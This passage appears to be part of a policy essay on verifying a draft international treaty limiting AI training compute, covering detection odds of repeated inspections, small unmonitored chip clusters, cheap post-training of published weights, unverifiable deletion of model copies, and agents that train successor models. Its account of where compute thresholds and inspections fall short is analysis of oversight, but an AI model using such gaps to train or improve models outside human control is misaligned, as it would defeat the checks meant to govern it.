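Suppose a monthly check has a 10 per cent chance of finding a continuing violation, independently of other months. The chance of finding it within a year is then 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 per cent. Adding a second, equally good and independent check raises this to about 92 per cent. Several weak checks can therefore deter people whom no single check would deter. In Gan's main example, a 32 per cent chance of detection in time is enough to deter cheating, and one 10 per cent check repeated monthly reaches that level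 in four months.

However, the assumption that checks are independent is optimistic. Suppose half of all violators hide so well that no check finds them, and each of the others has a 20 per cent chance of being caught each month. The average chance of detection in the first month is still 10 per cent, but the chance of catching a given violator within a year is only 47 per cent.

The violation also has to last long enough for somebody to notice. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second if each manages 4 × 10^14, or about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. They would need about five years for 10^24 operations but only 43 hours for 10^21. Inspectors checking monthly would have about 60 chances to find the longer project and at most one chance to catch the shorter one in progress. After that, they would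 have to rely on evidence such as notes, files or a team member who talked.

Better training methods would shorten even the five-year project. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years, and the same 16 chips could train it in about 67 days.

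### Why published weights weaken the checks

The five-year figure applies to somebody who builds a model from scratch. A person who downloads one starts with the original training run already done. The evidence of that run, such as the huge data centre and its power bill, is with the original developer, which leaves only the post-training to detect. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that post-training took 3.6 × 10^20 of the model's 5.7 × 10^22 operations, or less than 1 per cent. Sixteen chips could do that in about 16 hours.

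Leading companies now spend a much larger share on post-training, but a serious improvement can still fall below the usual computing limits. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters retrained an Alibaba model with 397 billion weights. The final run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000, and the project never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 operations a second, the run used at most about 7 × 10^23 operations, which is below the draft treaty's general ceiling and less than a tenth of the European Union's threshold.

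The model's average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5 on the company's own tests, which emphasize legal and tax work. That is one point below Claude Opus 4.8. Its programming score fell from 43.9 to 39.9, so it would probably be no better at building its own successor. The project also cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse. The example shows that a computing threshold can miss a substantial improvement, but it does not involve self-improvement.

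The draft treaty partly allows for this with a separate post-training ceiling of 10^23 operations, which the Thomson run probably exceeded. But the *Athanor* experiment, in which agents trained a general assistant, used at most a twentieth of that ceiling. Inspectors would have to watch far smaller clusters to enforce a ceiling low enough to cover it.

Published weights also weaken the checks that rely on people. If a downloaded model does the research, there may be no staff to interview and no potential whistleblowers. Scher notes that this is partly offset because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but nobody has to monitor a downloaded model on a private server.

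Stopping the use of a dangerous model would be much harder than stopping its training. Barnett points out that a model may take 10,000 or more chips to train but only a few to run. A government that promised to delete a dangerous model could not prove it had deleted every copy, because training leaves copies on many machines and there is no reliable way to verify deletion. Barnett concludes that an effective limit has to prevent anyone from training such models.

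### Whether partial checks are enough

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) calls hardware controls "no silver bullet", because researchers could keep improving their methods even if the world's computing power stopped growing. Koopmanschap and Barten add that inspectors who cannot find hidden chips can monitor only the chips that owners choose to show them. Barnett fears that governments will not notice when they pass the last point at which restraint is possible, since nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many. Gan's condition, that monitoring must cost no more than each country gains from an agreement, is also harder to meet if inspectors must check every server.

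Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, partly because they deliberately consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. For projects of that size, they think governments could eventually verify compliance by combining all six sources of evidence.

Scher's analysis partly supports concentrating on the largest actors. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so a secret project might need a large cluster to learn which of its discoveries matter. A legal ban would also drive away investors and most researchers. Scher guesses that total work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The argument about scale would weaken if AI agents became good at predicting which small results will hold up in large models, and Lin and colleagues have begun training agents to do this.

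Partial checks look most promising for an agreement that binds only the largest American and Chinese developers. Such an agreement might require a person to approve each new round of training. Inspectors would know where most of the chips were, so they could station auditors at those sites and compare the approvals with computing logs. Secret data centres would remain a problem, but a company that cheated on a large scale would have to trust many employees to keep quiet.

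Such an agreement would leave the three-country team alone, which would matter only if one rented server could produce a dangerous successor.
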